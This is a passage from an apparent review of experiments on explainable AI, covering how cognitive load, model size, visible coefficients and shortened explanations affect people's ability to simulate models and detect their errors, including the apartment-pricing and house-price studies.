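For the main experiment, the researchers recruited another 398 people and gave each of them one of three explanations of Boston house prices: a linear model shown as bars, a full GAM shown as curves, or a COGAM mixture of the two. They chose a mixture that was about as accurate as the full GAM and had about the same estimated cognitive load as the linear model.

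Participants studied the explanation for as long as they liked and rated the mental effort it took. With the explanation hidden, they drew the curves and set the bars from memory, then matched charts to feature names. Finally, they saw the explanation again and answered questions of the form "if this feature changes from *a* to *b*, by how much does the price change?"

| Measure | Result | Significance |
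|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Bars and mixture faster than curves | *p* = 0.0043 |
| Rated mental effort | Similar in all groups (average 5.77 out of 7) | Not significant |
| Reproducing the explanation from memory | Bars and mixture better than curves | *p* < 0.0001 |
| Matching charts to features | Similar in all groups (average 3.16 out of 4) | Not significant |
| Questions about changes, explanation visible | Curves best, then mixture, then bars | *p* < 0.0001 |

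Abdul and colleagues show the groups' average times and errors in a chart, and state only their order in the text.

Lower estimated load therefore improved reading and memory, but not simulation. Nobody had to predict the price of a whole house, so the closest test of simulation was the questions about changes, which people answered most accurately with the explanation that had the highest estimated load.

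The arithmetic probably explains much of this. A reader using a curve finds the heights at *a* and *b* and subtracts, while a reader using a bar has to multiply the slope by the change in the feature. One participant complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math", and another found negative slopes confusing. The questions also required reading only two points on a curve, so bends elsewhere added to the estimated load but not to the work. The number of visual chunks measures the total size of a display, which is a poor guide to the effort of using it for one input.

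The scoring may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers compared each answer with "the model", but they don't say whether this was the explanation the participant saw. If they compared every answer with a single, more accurate model, people who read the bars correctly would still have lost marks because of the linear model's simplifications.

In effect, the memory test also simulated the explanation, but a computer did the arithmetic using what each person remembered. It turned their drawings and bar settings into a small model and compared the model's outputs with those of the explanation. Participants who had studied curves did worse, so curves seem to be a bigger burden when people have to remember them than when they can still see them.

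*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of recommendations, also tests people after removing an explanation, and cautions that answers given this way reflect short-term retention as well as comprehension. Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with lower cognitive load help people form more accurate mental models. Their evidence supports this for what people remember, but not for what they can work out while looking at the explanation.

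Participants' opinions are inconclusive because the paper reports that people rated the bars and the mixture as easier to understand than the curves, but also describes the bars as the least easy to understand.

The participants were unusually good at reading charts. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey, 79% failed the screening test. Those who failed might well have struggled more with curves. The paper's group sizes add up to 381, which leaves 17 of the 398 participants unaccounted for.

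### How bends affect rated effort

A later experiment provides better evidence that bends feel demanding. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, 2025), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues fitted three kinds of GAM to 20 real datasets and picked 144 single curves with a wide range of shapes. They removed the labels so that only the shape could affect the ratings. Fifty-seven people then rated the curves from 1 ("very, very low mental effort") to 9 ("very, very high mental effort"), with at least 12 people rating each curve.

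The researchers compared several measures of shape, including the curve's length, its visual chunks and its number of *kinks*, meaning local peaks and troughs. The best predictor was the logarithm of the number of kinks, which explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings:

rated load = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

The formula predicts a rating of 3.94 for a curve with 4 kinks, 4.40 for one with 6 and 7.14 for one with 50. Each extra kink adds less than the one before. The second adds 0.56 to the predicted rating, and the twelfth adds only 0.11. The COGAM formula instead counts every chunk equally, so it gives a curve with 50 kinks ten times the load of a curve with 4. A scale that stops at 9 would flatten the ratings somewhat, but people may also stop following individual bends and see a very jagged curve as noise.

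Kruschel and colleagues suggest that counting kinks may be a better measure than counting visual chunks, as earlier research did. The two counts are almost equivalent, however, because a smooth curve always has one more chunk than it has kinks. The logarithm of the number of chunks explained 85.7% of the variance, so a designer could use either. The counts evidently differed on some plots, perhaps because some GAMs produce curves with flat steps.

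The 86.4% figure applies to averages, which hide most of the disagreement between people. When participants chose the more demanding of two curves, the kink formula matched their choice 75% of the time, predicted the opposite 16% of the time and predicted a tie 9% of the time. Curve length matched their choice slightly more often, at 78%.

Ratings of load don't measure how accurately people can simulate a model, since a curve that looks tiring may still be easy to use for one input. Kruschel and colleagues asked participants to read values from curves before the ratings, and they mention a preliminary analysis in which more people made errors on curves with a higher predicted load. This is promising, but reading one unlabelled curve is only part of simulating a GAM, which requires reading every curve and adding up the results.

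The difference in study design may explain why ratings worked here but not in the COGAM experiment. Kruschel and colleagues' participants each rated 32 curves and could compare them, whereas Abdul and colleagues' participants each saw only one explanation. Most found it demanding, so there was little room for the groups to differ.

### When ratings, times and answers disagree

Researchers can estimate cognitive load by asking people how hard they worked, timing them or scoring their answers. *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) compared all three. Herm recruited 271 prospective physicians and analysed the answers of 246. Each judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, once with no explanation of an image classifier's decision and once with each of five kinds of explanation.

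| Explanation | Median rated effort (1–7) | Correct diagnoses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 72.6 seconds |
| How the whole model works | 5 | 55% | 51.7 seconds |
| What change would alter the output | 5 | 65% | 49.8 seconds |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60.1 seconds |
| Why the model did not choose the other output | 3 | 81% | 38.9 seconds |
| Which parts of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 34.5 seconds |

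The three measures mostly agree. The main exception is that people rated similar images as less effort than an explanation of what would change the output, but spent ten seconds longer on the images. Looking through several pictures may take longer without being harder.

The table also shows that a task can take more effort when there is less to read. Students worked hardest with no explanation, because they had to find the signs of disease themselves. An estimate such as COGAM's would be zero for that condition, because it counts only what is on the screen.

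Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between rated effort and performance, but this greatly overstates how well an individual's rating predicts their answer. He appears to have calculated it from only seven data points, one for the percentage of correct answers at each level of the effort scale. Students who rated the effort as "extremely low" were not the most accurate, and Herm suggests that people may get careless when a task seems easy. The correlation between rated effort and time was 0.45.

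We can learn little about simulation from his results, because the students were diagnosing patients and did not have to predict the classifier's output. The explanations differed in kind as well as size, so we can't infer from the experiment what would happen if a designer shortened one of them.

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) measured both rated cognitive load and the ability to simulate a model. 64 students had half an hour to explore a classifier with five input features, using examples of changes that would reverse its output. One group saw examples generated with fixed settings, another saw examples generated with random settings, and a third adjusted the settings with sliders.

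Average ratings of mental demand were 10.1 with fixed settings, 12.4 with random ones and 14.6 with sliders, a significant difference. But the groups predicted the classifier's output for new cases about equally well. The slider group reported the most mental demand but spent the least time on each case, at 52 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for the group with random settings.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on simulation, because each group had only about 21 students and the prediction test had few questions. Kölmel and colleagues also varied the controls and tried to keep the information the same, so the extra load came from operating the tool as well as from understanding the model. Even so, the study shows that rated load can rise clearly without a clear fall in simulation accuracy.

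Speed can be misleading too, as Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) found in *Incremental XAI*, where 160 people simulated a model of house prices. One group had learned from a single set of coefficients for all houses, and three groups had learned from more detailed explanations that used different coefficients for different houses. With the explanations hidden, the single-set group and one of the other groups were about equally fast, averaging 47 seconds per house, while the remaining two averaged 56 seconds. But the single-set group had an average simulation error of $270,000, compared with $173,000 for the other groups. Ratings of how easy the task was did not differ significantly. In this study, time alone would not have separated the explanation that led to the worst predictions from the other fast one, and ease ratings would not have separated any of the four.

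People's ratings of their own understanding may be least useful when an explanation is imperfect. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people used highlighted sections of a graph to predict a simulated classifier's decisions. The researchers varied how well the highlights matched the sections the classifier used, from 55% to 100%. Self-ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the match was perfect. Simplified explanations rarely match their models perfectly, so designers who simplify have particular reason to test directly how well people can predict the model's decisions.

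## Fewer features, visible workings and the detection of model errors

In the apartment experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated what the apartment had actually sold for. The two-feature model with visible workings was the easiest to simulate, but on ordinary apartments people didn't follow it more closely than an eight-feature model with hidden workings. On an apartment that the models badly overpriced, people who could see a model's workings corrected its prediction less than people who couldn't.

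### Following the model on ordinary apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how closely people followed the model by their *deviation*, the absolute difference between the model's prediction (*m*) and the person's own final estimate (*u*ₐ), or |*m* − *u*ₐ|. They also measured how far each estimate was from the actual selling price. These are the averages for the ten typical apartments in the first experiment:

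| Group | Deviation from the model | Error in estimating the selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-2 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear-8 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black-box-2 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black-box-8 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

Having a model helped people a great deal, but they would have done even better by repeating the displayed prediction for each of the ten apartments. Their estimates would then have differed from the selling prices by about $165,000 on average.

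The researchers had predicted that the clear-2 group would deviate less than the black-box-8 group. It deviated by $4,000 more, a difference that chance could easily explain (*t*(994) = 0.67, *p* = 0.5). The published figures imply a standard error of roughly $6,000, so any reduction in deviation from the small visible model was probably no more than about $8,000. The second experiment, with scaled-down prices, also found no significant difference (*p* = 0.63).

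People's stated confidence in the model was a poor indicator of how closely they followed its predictions. In the first experiment, the clear-2 group expressed more confidence in the predictions than the black-box-8 group, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed them no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was much smaller and not significant.

Deviation has a weakness as a measure of influence, because a person may end up near the model's prediction without having moved towards it. Suppose the model predicts $1,000,000. Cara first guesses $600,000, Dev first guesses $950,000, and both settle on $975,000 after seeing the prediction. Each deviates by $25,000, but the model influenced Cara far more. The third experiment therefore used *weight of advice*, which compares a person's first estimate (*u*₁) with their final one (*u*₂):

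weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Cara's weight is 375,000 / 400,000, or 0.94, and Dev's is 25,000 / 50,000, or 0.5. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the model's prediction, and a weight of 0 means they ignored it.

The researchers analysed the answers of 999 new participants, about 200 in each group. Everyone estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before learning that there would be a model, then estimated them again after seeing its predictions. Participants gave the predictions an average weight of 0.64 in both clear groups, 0.55 with black-box-2 and 0.60 with black-box-8. The planned comparison between clear-2 and black-box-8 was again not significant (*t*(819) = 1.27, *p* = 0.205). A fifth group saw the black-box-8 predictions under the label "Human Expert" and gave them a weight of 0.61, so the label made almost no difference.

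Visible workings may still have had some influence. In an appendix analysis comparing both clear groups with both black-box groups, participants gave significantly more weight to the clear models (*p* = 0.001), while the number of features had no significant effect (*p* = 0.15). But in the first experiment, the clear groups deviated from the model by about $12,000 more than the black-box groups (*p* = 0.016), which suggests the opposite effect. For ordinary apartments, the effect of visibility therefore seems to be small and to depend on the procedure.

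Two recent studies found similar results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people forecast the demand for rental bikes with help from a model. Their average error was 108.8 with a visible model and 115.9 with a hidden one, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people could accept an AI's estimate of a house's price or give their own, and they tended to be further off when they gave their own.

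### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

Deferring to a model is a bad policy when the model is badly wrong. To test error detection, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. They always showed it last, in case a glaring mistake made people distrust the other predictions. The two-feature model prices it like this:

(3 × $350,000) + (726 × $1,000) − $260,000 = $1,516,000

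The formula would predict $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. It adds as much for the third bathroom as for the first, even though a third bathroom in such a small home would take up space that a buyer probably wants for something else. The eight-feature model has the same fault and predicts $1,475,960, so all four groups saw a prediction of $1.5 million. In the second experiment, the corresponding prediction was about $150,000.

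| Group | Average final estimate, experiment 1 | Average final estimate, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-2 | $1.48 million | $146,000 |
| Clear-8 | $1.38 million | $136,000 |
| Black-box-2 | $1.36 million | $132,000 |
| Black-box-8 | $1.25 million | $122,000 |

People who could see the workings stayed significantly closer to the inflated prediction (*F*(1, 994) = 8.81, *p* = 0.003). The researchers had expected the opposite but had registered only that the groups would differ. Before the second experiment, they registered the prediction that visible workings would reduce correction, and the data supported it (*t*(594) = −4.16, *p* < 0.001).

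There is no such evidence that fewer features helped. The effect of the number of features was not significant in the first experiment (*p* = 0.29) and only just significant in the second (*p* = 0.045), where the averages suggest that people corrected the two-feature model *less*. The group that was best at simulating its model had the highest average estimate in both experiments.

In the first experiment, average estimates were about $125,000 higher with visible workings than with hidden ones, and about $105,000 higher with two features than with eight, but only the effect of visibility was significant. A likely reason is that the tests used absolute deviation from the model's prediction, which treats estimates of $1.7 million and $1.3 million as equal corrections. The clear-2 average of $1.48 million could therefore include many people who moved away from the prediction, some down and some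 up. A test of whether people moved *down* might show more clearly whether the number of features mattered.

The apartment was invented and has no selling price, so lower estimates count as better only because the researchers judged that the models overpriced it. A real but less extreme apartment, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, provides a check because it sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicts $1,190,000 for it and the eight-feature model $1,099,550. People with no model came closer to the selling price than people who had one, the reverse of what happened with ordinary apartments. Among those who had a model, people who could see its workings made larger errors in both experiments (*p* < 0.001 and *p* = 0.008).

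For this apartment, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, and the researchers suggest that its layout may not have been odd enough. This is hard to reconcile with the difference in errors, since an estimate further from the low selling price should normally be closer to the model's high prediction. Both results could hold if some people in the clear groups guessed even higher than the model.

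### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons why people failed to correct the model's error. One is *information overload*. The numbers in a visible model may draw people's attention away from the apartment, so that they fail to notice its strange layout. The researchers distinguish this overload of visual attention from the load on working memory discussed in other studies of model size.

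The other proposed cause is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their own simulation of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Those in the clear-2 group who had correctly worked out $1.5 million therefore had an inflated figure in front of them. People in the black-box groups apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and so guessed that it would predict a lower price. Their guesses were wrong about the model, but may have been better anchors. On this account, people who simulate a model accurately find its errors harder to correct.

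Anchoring fits the order of the groups better than overload does. The clear-8 group had by far the most numbers to look at, so it should have corrected least if overload were the main problem. But it corrected more than the clear-2 group, with an average estimate about $100,000 lower. Anchoring would make the clear-2 group correct least, since its members were the best at simulating their model. Overload could still have contributed, but it can't explain this difference.

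In the third experiment, where people first made their own estimates, correction no longer differed significantly between clear and black-box models for either the three-bathroom apartment (*p* = 0.85) or the two-bathroom one (*p* = 0.34). Both explanations can account for this, because people had already looked at each apartment without a model to distract them, and the figure on the screen during their final estimate was their own unaided guess instead of a simulation.

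But the third experiment also cut the training phase from ten apartments to three and removed the simulation task, so we can't tell which change mattered. The number of features did have a significant effect on deviation for the three-bathroom apartment (*p* = 0.001), but the test doesn't show which model people corrected more, and the paper doesn't discuss the result. The researchers suggest asking people for their own prediction before showing them a model, which seems sensible and easy to do, but they present it as an idea for future research.

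### Warning people about an unusual apartment

The fourth experiment was designed to separate the two causes. Participants did not simulate the model, so they had no simulated value to anchor on, and half of them got a warning whenever an apartment was unusual. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, either clear or black-box, because the number of features had not seemed to affect error detection much. They saw the earlier three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model values at $1,140,000.

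| Group | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black-box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, with warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black-box, with warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

This time the researchers tested the signed difference, *u*ₐ − *m*, so only lower estimates counted as corrections. Without a warning, people again corrected the clear model by about $110,000 less than the black box for each apartment (both *p* < 0.001). The warning lowered estimates overall (both *p* < 0.001), and among people who saw it, the difference between the clear and black-box models was no longer significant (*p* = 0.996 and *p* = 0.10).

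A difference that is no longer significant may still exist. The gap shrank from $110,000 to almost nothing for the 726-square-foot apartment, and from $110,000 to $50,000 for the 350-square-foot apartment. By a rough calculation from the published results, the first change is about two and a half standard errors and the second is less than one and a half. The warning probably removed the disadvantage of visible workings for the larger apartment, but it may have only reduced it for the smaller one.

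The experiment gives clearer evidence about anchoring. The gap between clear-2 and black-box-2 was $120,000 in the first experiment, where people had their own simulations in view, and still $110,000 when they made no simulation. Anchoring on a simulated value may contribute, but it probably isn't the main reason people corrected the visible model less.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take the effect of the warning as support for overload, since a warning should help people who have failed to notice the layout. But a screenshot in their paper shows that the warning not only pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms but also included a request to consider it when making predictions. A participant who had already noticed all three bathrooms, and had trusted the model to price them, would also have had reason to lower their estimate after reading that.

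The small amount of added information is another difficulty for the overload explanation. The visible two-feature model adds only two coefficients and an adjustment factor to what a black-box participant sees. It would be surprising if three numbers kept people from noticing an apartment's strangest feature, especially when one of them is the coefficient for bathrooms.

Visible workings might instead make a wrong prediction more convincing. A black-box participant sees a predicted price of $1.5 million for a small apartment and no reason for it. A clear-2 participant can see that the model adds $350,000 for each of three bathrooms, which may seem like a good reason. The experiments can't rule this out, because they include no record of where participants looked or what they noticed. Researchers could ask participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had, or add as many irrelevant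 numbers to the black-box display as there are coefficients in the clear one. If the irrelevant numbers reduced correction as much as the coefficients did, overload would be the better explanation.

The fourth experiment also leaves open how well a warning would work with a longer formula. If detail distracts people, a warning might help even more with eight visible coefficients than with two. But it might help less if people are too busy with the formula to act on the warning.

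All the evidence about unusual apartments comes from one team, and as of late 2026 no other team appears to have published a direct replication. Recent work bears only indirectly on the explanations. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received an AI's recommendation with analyses written by a language model, shown either all at once or one by one. Neither arrangement significantly changed their accuracy or their reliance on the AI, compared with a group that saw no analyses. If the main problem with extra information were taking it in all at once, we might expect showing the analyses one by one to help. But the analyses came in a random order, so people didn't necessarily see the most useful one first.

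*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) fits the idea that an explanation can make a bad prediction convincing. The study corrupted the inputs to a model that forecasts consumption and generated written explanations that accurately described how the model had used them. The judges, which were language models, recognised 30% of the unreliable predictions without an explanation and only 15% with one. On normal inputs, the share of predictions that they correctly accepted rose from 95% without an explanation to 98% with one. The explanations seem to have made the judges more likely to accept any prediction, good or bad. People might not react in the same way.

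### Knowing what a model will say and whether it is right

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, the relationship the model has learned, and the model's errors, which are the cases where the two relationships disagree. A simulation test measures only a person's knowledge of the model, but finding the model's errors also requires some knowledge of the true relationship.

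The price of the three-bathroom apartment is doubtful because few people want three bathrooms and one bedroom. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after a story about a model that is good at predicting whether people will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person. The clear-2 participants were in a similar position, because they could see that the apartment had one bedroom and that the formula did not include bedrooms.

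Knowing a model's workings can help someone who is looking for errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments after studying the coefficients and seeing that the models would overvalue extra bathrooms. But they were looking for a flaw, whereas their participants were pricing one apartment after another and had no particular reason to expect a flaw.

People can also learn when a model fails without knowing how it works. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which workers on Mechanical Turk inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI system named Marvin recommended whether to label each object as defective. A worker who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while overriding it cost nothing and earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only when Marvin had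 more than an 80% chance of being right:

(0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 16) = 0

The researchers decided in advance which objects Marvin would get wrong. They call the line between its right and wrong answers the *error boundary*. In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds had largely worked out that colour didn't matter.

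Simpler patterns of error were easier to learn. Workers scored higher when one combination, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's mistakes than when it took two. The share of workers who made the right choice rose over time when all the errors fell inside the pattern, even if Marvin was sometimes right there. That share stayed close to 50% when Marvin usually failed inside the pattern but sometimes failed outside it too.

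However, a longer description of the errors was not always harder to learn. With the same number of visible features, workers scored higher when the errors were described by a single combination with more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific. A combination with more conditions may also apply to fewer objects, in which case workers who never learned it would have lost less money.

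Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues describe this as consistent with the apartment experiments, but the two studies varied different things. Workers in the game never saw how Marvin reached its recommendations, and extra features gave them more possible patterns to consider. In the apartment experiments, all participants saw the same eight facts. The game's results therefore give some reason to remove irrelevant facts from the screen, but they aren't evidence that a shorter visible formula helps people notice errors.

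The evidence from the game is also fairly thin. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed people who tried but couldn't learn the pattern. The researchers report the results in charts, without significance tests. The workers also learned from feedback after every choice, which the apartment participants didn't get in the test phase.

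Without feedback, people have to rely on what they already know. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud as they used an AI's predictions. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. The AI was wrong in 6 of the 16 cases. Participants overrode it for three main reasons:

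- They had a strong opinion about the answer. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some drivers are well paid.
- They disagreed with the weight that the explanation gave to a feature.
- They saw signs that the prediction was unreliable, such as the AI's mistakes on similar cases.

Each participant saw both feature-based and example-based explanations. The feature-based ones showed how much each fact or word contributed to the prediction, so they resemble the visible coefficients in the apartment experiments. The example-based ones showed two similar people, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

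Feature-based explanations did little to protect people from the AI's errors. Participants first judged the cases alone. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 13 of 31 cases with feature-based explanations and in 24 of 38 with examples. When both had been wrong, participants switched to the right answer in 3 of 47 cases with feature-based explanations and in 10 of 40 with examples. Overall accuracy with examples was about 71% in both tasks, higher than for participants alone (about 60%) or the AI alone (62.5%).

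Some think-aloud comments support the idea that an explanation can distract people from the case. In the biography task, coloured highlights marked the words that had influenced the AI. One participant said this encouraged them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the text. Another complained that the highlights made them "think less". People who saw examples found it easier to judge the case before turning to the explanation.

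The examples also showed whether the AI had been right about similar people, which coefficients and highlights do not. When the AI had been wrong about both people in the examples, most participants who had started with the right answer looked for reasons to reject its prediction. Similarly, an apartment buyer might learn more from the predicted and actual prices of two small apartments with too many bathrooms than from the formula.

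Chen and colleagues treat their numbers as exploratory because each task had only 13 participants. They had no condition in which people saw the AI's predictions without explanations. Participants who abandoned a correct answer may have been swayed by the prediction alone, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from the feature-based explanations. It provides better evidence that examples with known answers helped more than feature weights did, because the same people used both.

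## What is lost when an explanation is shortened

People who followed the apartment formula exactly would always predict the model's output correctly, because the formula was the model. When an explanation only approximates a model, each cut can make it less faithful to the model. Shortening it may therefore reduce readers' mistakes but add errors from the explanation itself. In the few experiments on this trade-off, the simplest explanation was rarely the best.

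### Perfect use of an imperfect rule

Suppose a bank's loan model is too complex to show, and applicants can read one of two explanations. The short one is a single rule, under which anyone with a missed payment is refused and everyone else is approved. It agrees with the model on 80% of applicants. People apply the rule without error, so their simulation accuracy is also 80%.

The longer explanation has several rules and agrees with the model on 95 applicants in 100, but people apply it correctly only 80% of the time. For 100 applicants, the results are:

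| | Explanation agrees with the model | Explanation disagrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reader applies it correctly | 76 right | 4 wrong |
| Reader misapplies it | 19 wrong | 1 right |

Readers of the longer explanation predict the model correctly 77% of the time, slightly less often than readers of the single rule. With fidelity *f* and a share *a* of correct applications, the general formula is:

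simulation accuracy = *fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)

The formula assumes that people rely only on the explanation and that the model has two possible outputs. A reader who misapplies the explanation therefore gives the opposite answer, which occasionally matches the model's output. If there were many possible outputs, such matches would be rare and accuracy would be close to 76%.

The formula also assumes that readers slip equally often whether or not the explanation agrees with the model. If they slipped only on applicants for whom the longer explanation agrees with the model, their accuracy with it would be 75%. If their slips included all five applicants for whom it disagrees, their accuracy would be 85%, higher than with the shorter explanation.

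Under the original assumptions, the longer explanation works better once people apply it correctly more than five times in six. Practice or a clearer layout might help them do that, but neither can raise the short rule's accuracy above 80%. The short rule may also fail for the same kind of applicant every time. If the model does not count missed payments against people with high incomes, a reader of the short rule will be wrong about every such applicant.

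Baer and colleagues tested how well people could predict a classifier using highlights on graphs. Making the highlights moderately less correct reduced people's accuracy, but reducing correctness further changed little, perhaps because people stopped relying on highlights that were often wrong. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted the classifier well.

The trade-off also makes a null result hard to interpret. In *Rules or Weights?*, people predicted a neural network about equally well with three coefficients as with six. The extra coefficients may have made no difference, or they may have raised the explanation's fidelity while causing people to make more mistakes. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by asking people to predict both the explanation's output and the model's.

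In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predict a language model's answers to follow-up questions before and after seeing the model's explanation. Repeating this with full and shortened explanations would show how much each cut reduces the improvement in people's predictions.

### Simplifying a music recommender

A designer can shorten an explanation by covering fewer parts of the system or by describing a simpler system than the real one. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied these separately in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). They called an explanation *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system, and *sound* to the extent that what it says about the system is true. The single loan rule loses soundness because it replaces the model with a simpler one.

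Their system recommended songs in two stages. It searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for 15 people with similar tastes to the participant, and picked artists those people liked. It then chose songs by those artists with a collection of 100 decision trees. Participants received paper explanations in one of four versions:

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Flow chart of the whole system |
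|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
| High | Low | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | Tree with one feature | 15 | Yes |

The 17 participants had no background in computer science, and only four or five of them read each version. Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. The researchers scored their understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

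Most readers of the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to offer the best balance. Three of the top four scorers had read the fullest version. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, since readers of the two less complete versions had the worst scores. Readers of the two most complete versions also named fewer features that the system didn't use, an average of 4.6 compared with 6.3 for the others.

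More detail didn't always make an explanation feel more taxing. The researchers added up ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration, and compared the total with how worthwhile people found the explanations. Readers of the two most complete versions reported the best balance between the two. Those who got accurate detail about the trees but little about the rest of the system found their explanations more taxing and less worthwhile.

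Both ways of simplifying had drawbacks. Readers of the two versions with the sampled trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as other readers (7.0 times per reader, compared with 3.3). The one-feature tree made people suspicious, and its readers gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them, who kept seeing loudness as the reason for a recommendation, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that".

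When users won't read a full explanation, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to reduce its soundness and preserve its completeness. That may suit people who want a general idea of the system, but it is risky for people who need to simulate it. To predict whether the system would choose a particular song, a person would need the part of the explanation that this advice simplifies.

The study didn't test simulation, so it can't show how shortening an explanation affects people's ability to simulate a system. Its scoring also somewhat favoured complete explanations, because participants got credit for describing how the system chose artists, and only the most complete versions included a flow chart of that process. Each group was so small that one or two unusually able participants could have changed the ranking.

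### A general formula with adjustments for special cases

The house-price study by Bo and colleagues provides better evidence, because it measured how well people predicted both the explanation and the AI. The AI was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Every explanation used the same four features (number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age) plus a fixed adjustment. The explanations differed in how many sets of coefficients they had:

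- *Global:* one set for all houses.
- *Subglobal:* one set for typical houses and another for those of 2,500 square feet or more.
- *Incremental:* one set for typical houses, plus changes to some of those coefficients for large houses.
- *Local:* a new set for each house, fitted to similar houses.

In the incremental version, for example, living area is worth $95,000 per thousand square feet in a typical house. Large houses add $120,000 to that rate, making it $215,000. The training procedure penalises the total size of these changes, so that many of them shrink to zero and readers have less to remember. In effect, it minimises

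squared disagreement with the AI + *λ* × (total size of the changes)

where a higher *λ* gives a simpler explanation.

The global explanation differed from the AI's predictions by $68,400 on average, the incremental one by $53,800, the subglobal one by $48,500 and the local ones by $32,400. The incremental explanation lost a little fidelity in exchange for simplicity, but much less than the global one did. How much fidelity a designer has to give up depends on the data, as COGAM's results on four datasets also showed.

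Each participant used one kind of explanation for 30 houses. They first estimated the explanation's output and the AI's prediction from the house's features alone. Next, they saw the explanation and estimated the AI's prediction again. Finally, they saw the AI's actual prediction, so they could learn from their mistakes. Bo and colleagues report the average errors for combined groups:

| What people estimated | Groups with smaller errors | Other groups |
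|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction, explanation visible | Subglobal, incremental and local: $66,000 | Global: $145,100 |
| AI's prediction, explanation hidden | Subglobal, incremental and local: $172,600 | Global: $270,100 |
| Explanation's output, explanation hidden | Subglobal and incremental: $134,200 | Global and local: $231,600 |

The global explanation did badly even in the last comparison, where its low fidelity to the AI shouldn't matter. Bo and colleagues had expected people to reproduce it best because it had the fewest numbers to remember. Seeing the AI's predictions as feedback may have made the explanation harder to learn, because they often contradicted it.

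Low fidelity also doesn't fully explain the result when participants could see the explanation. They could have copied its calculated price, which was on the screen. A rough calculation from the fidelity figures suggests that copying the global explanation's price would have given an average error of about $81,000 on this mixture of houses, far below the group's $145,100. The other groups' errors were much closer to what copying would have given them. People may have noticed that the global explanation was often wrong and replaced its estimates with worse guesses of their own.

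The recall test gives only limited support to the claim that incremental explanations are more memorable. After the 30 houses, participants tried to reproduce the coefficients. The incremental group recalled the fixed adjustment better than the global and local groups, by an average of $456,000, but not significantly better than the subglobal group. Recall of most other coefficients did not differ significantly between groups.

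These results suggest that designers can sometimes organise information instead of removing it. The incremental group was about as fast as the global group and predicted the AI about as well as the slower subglobal group. The subglobal group's accuracy shows that separate information about large houses was enough to improve predictions, so organising it as changes to a general formula mainly made people faster, by about nine seconds per house.

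The experiment didn't test whether people should learn the general case first, because typical and large houses appeared in random order. It also used only four features and one division between houses. The longer explanations might have been less useful to the 336 people who failed the screening questions.

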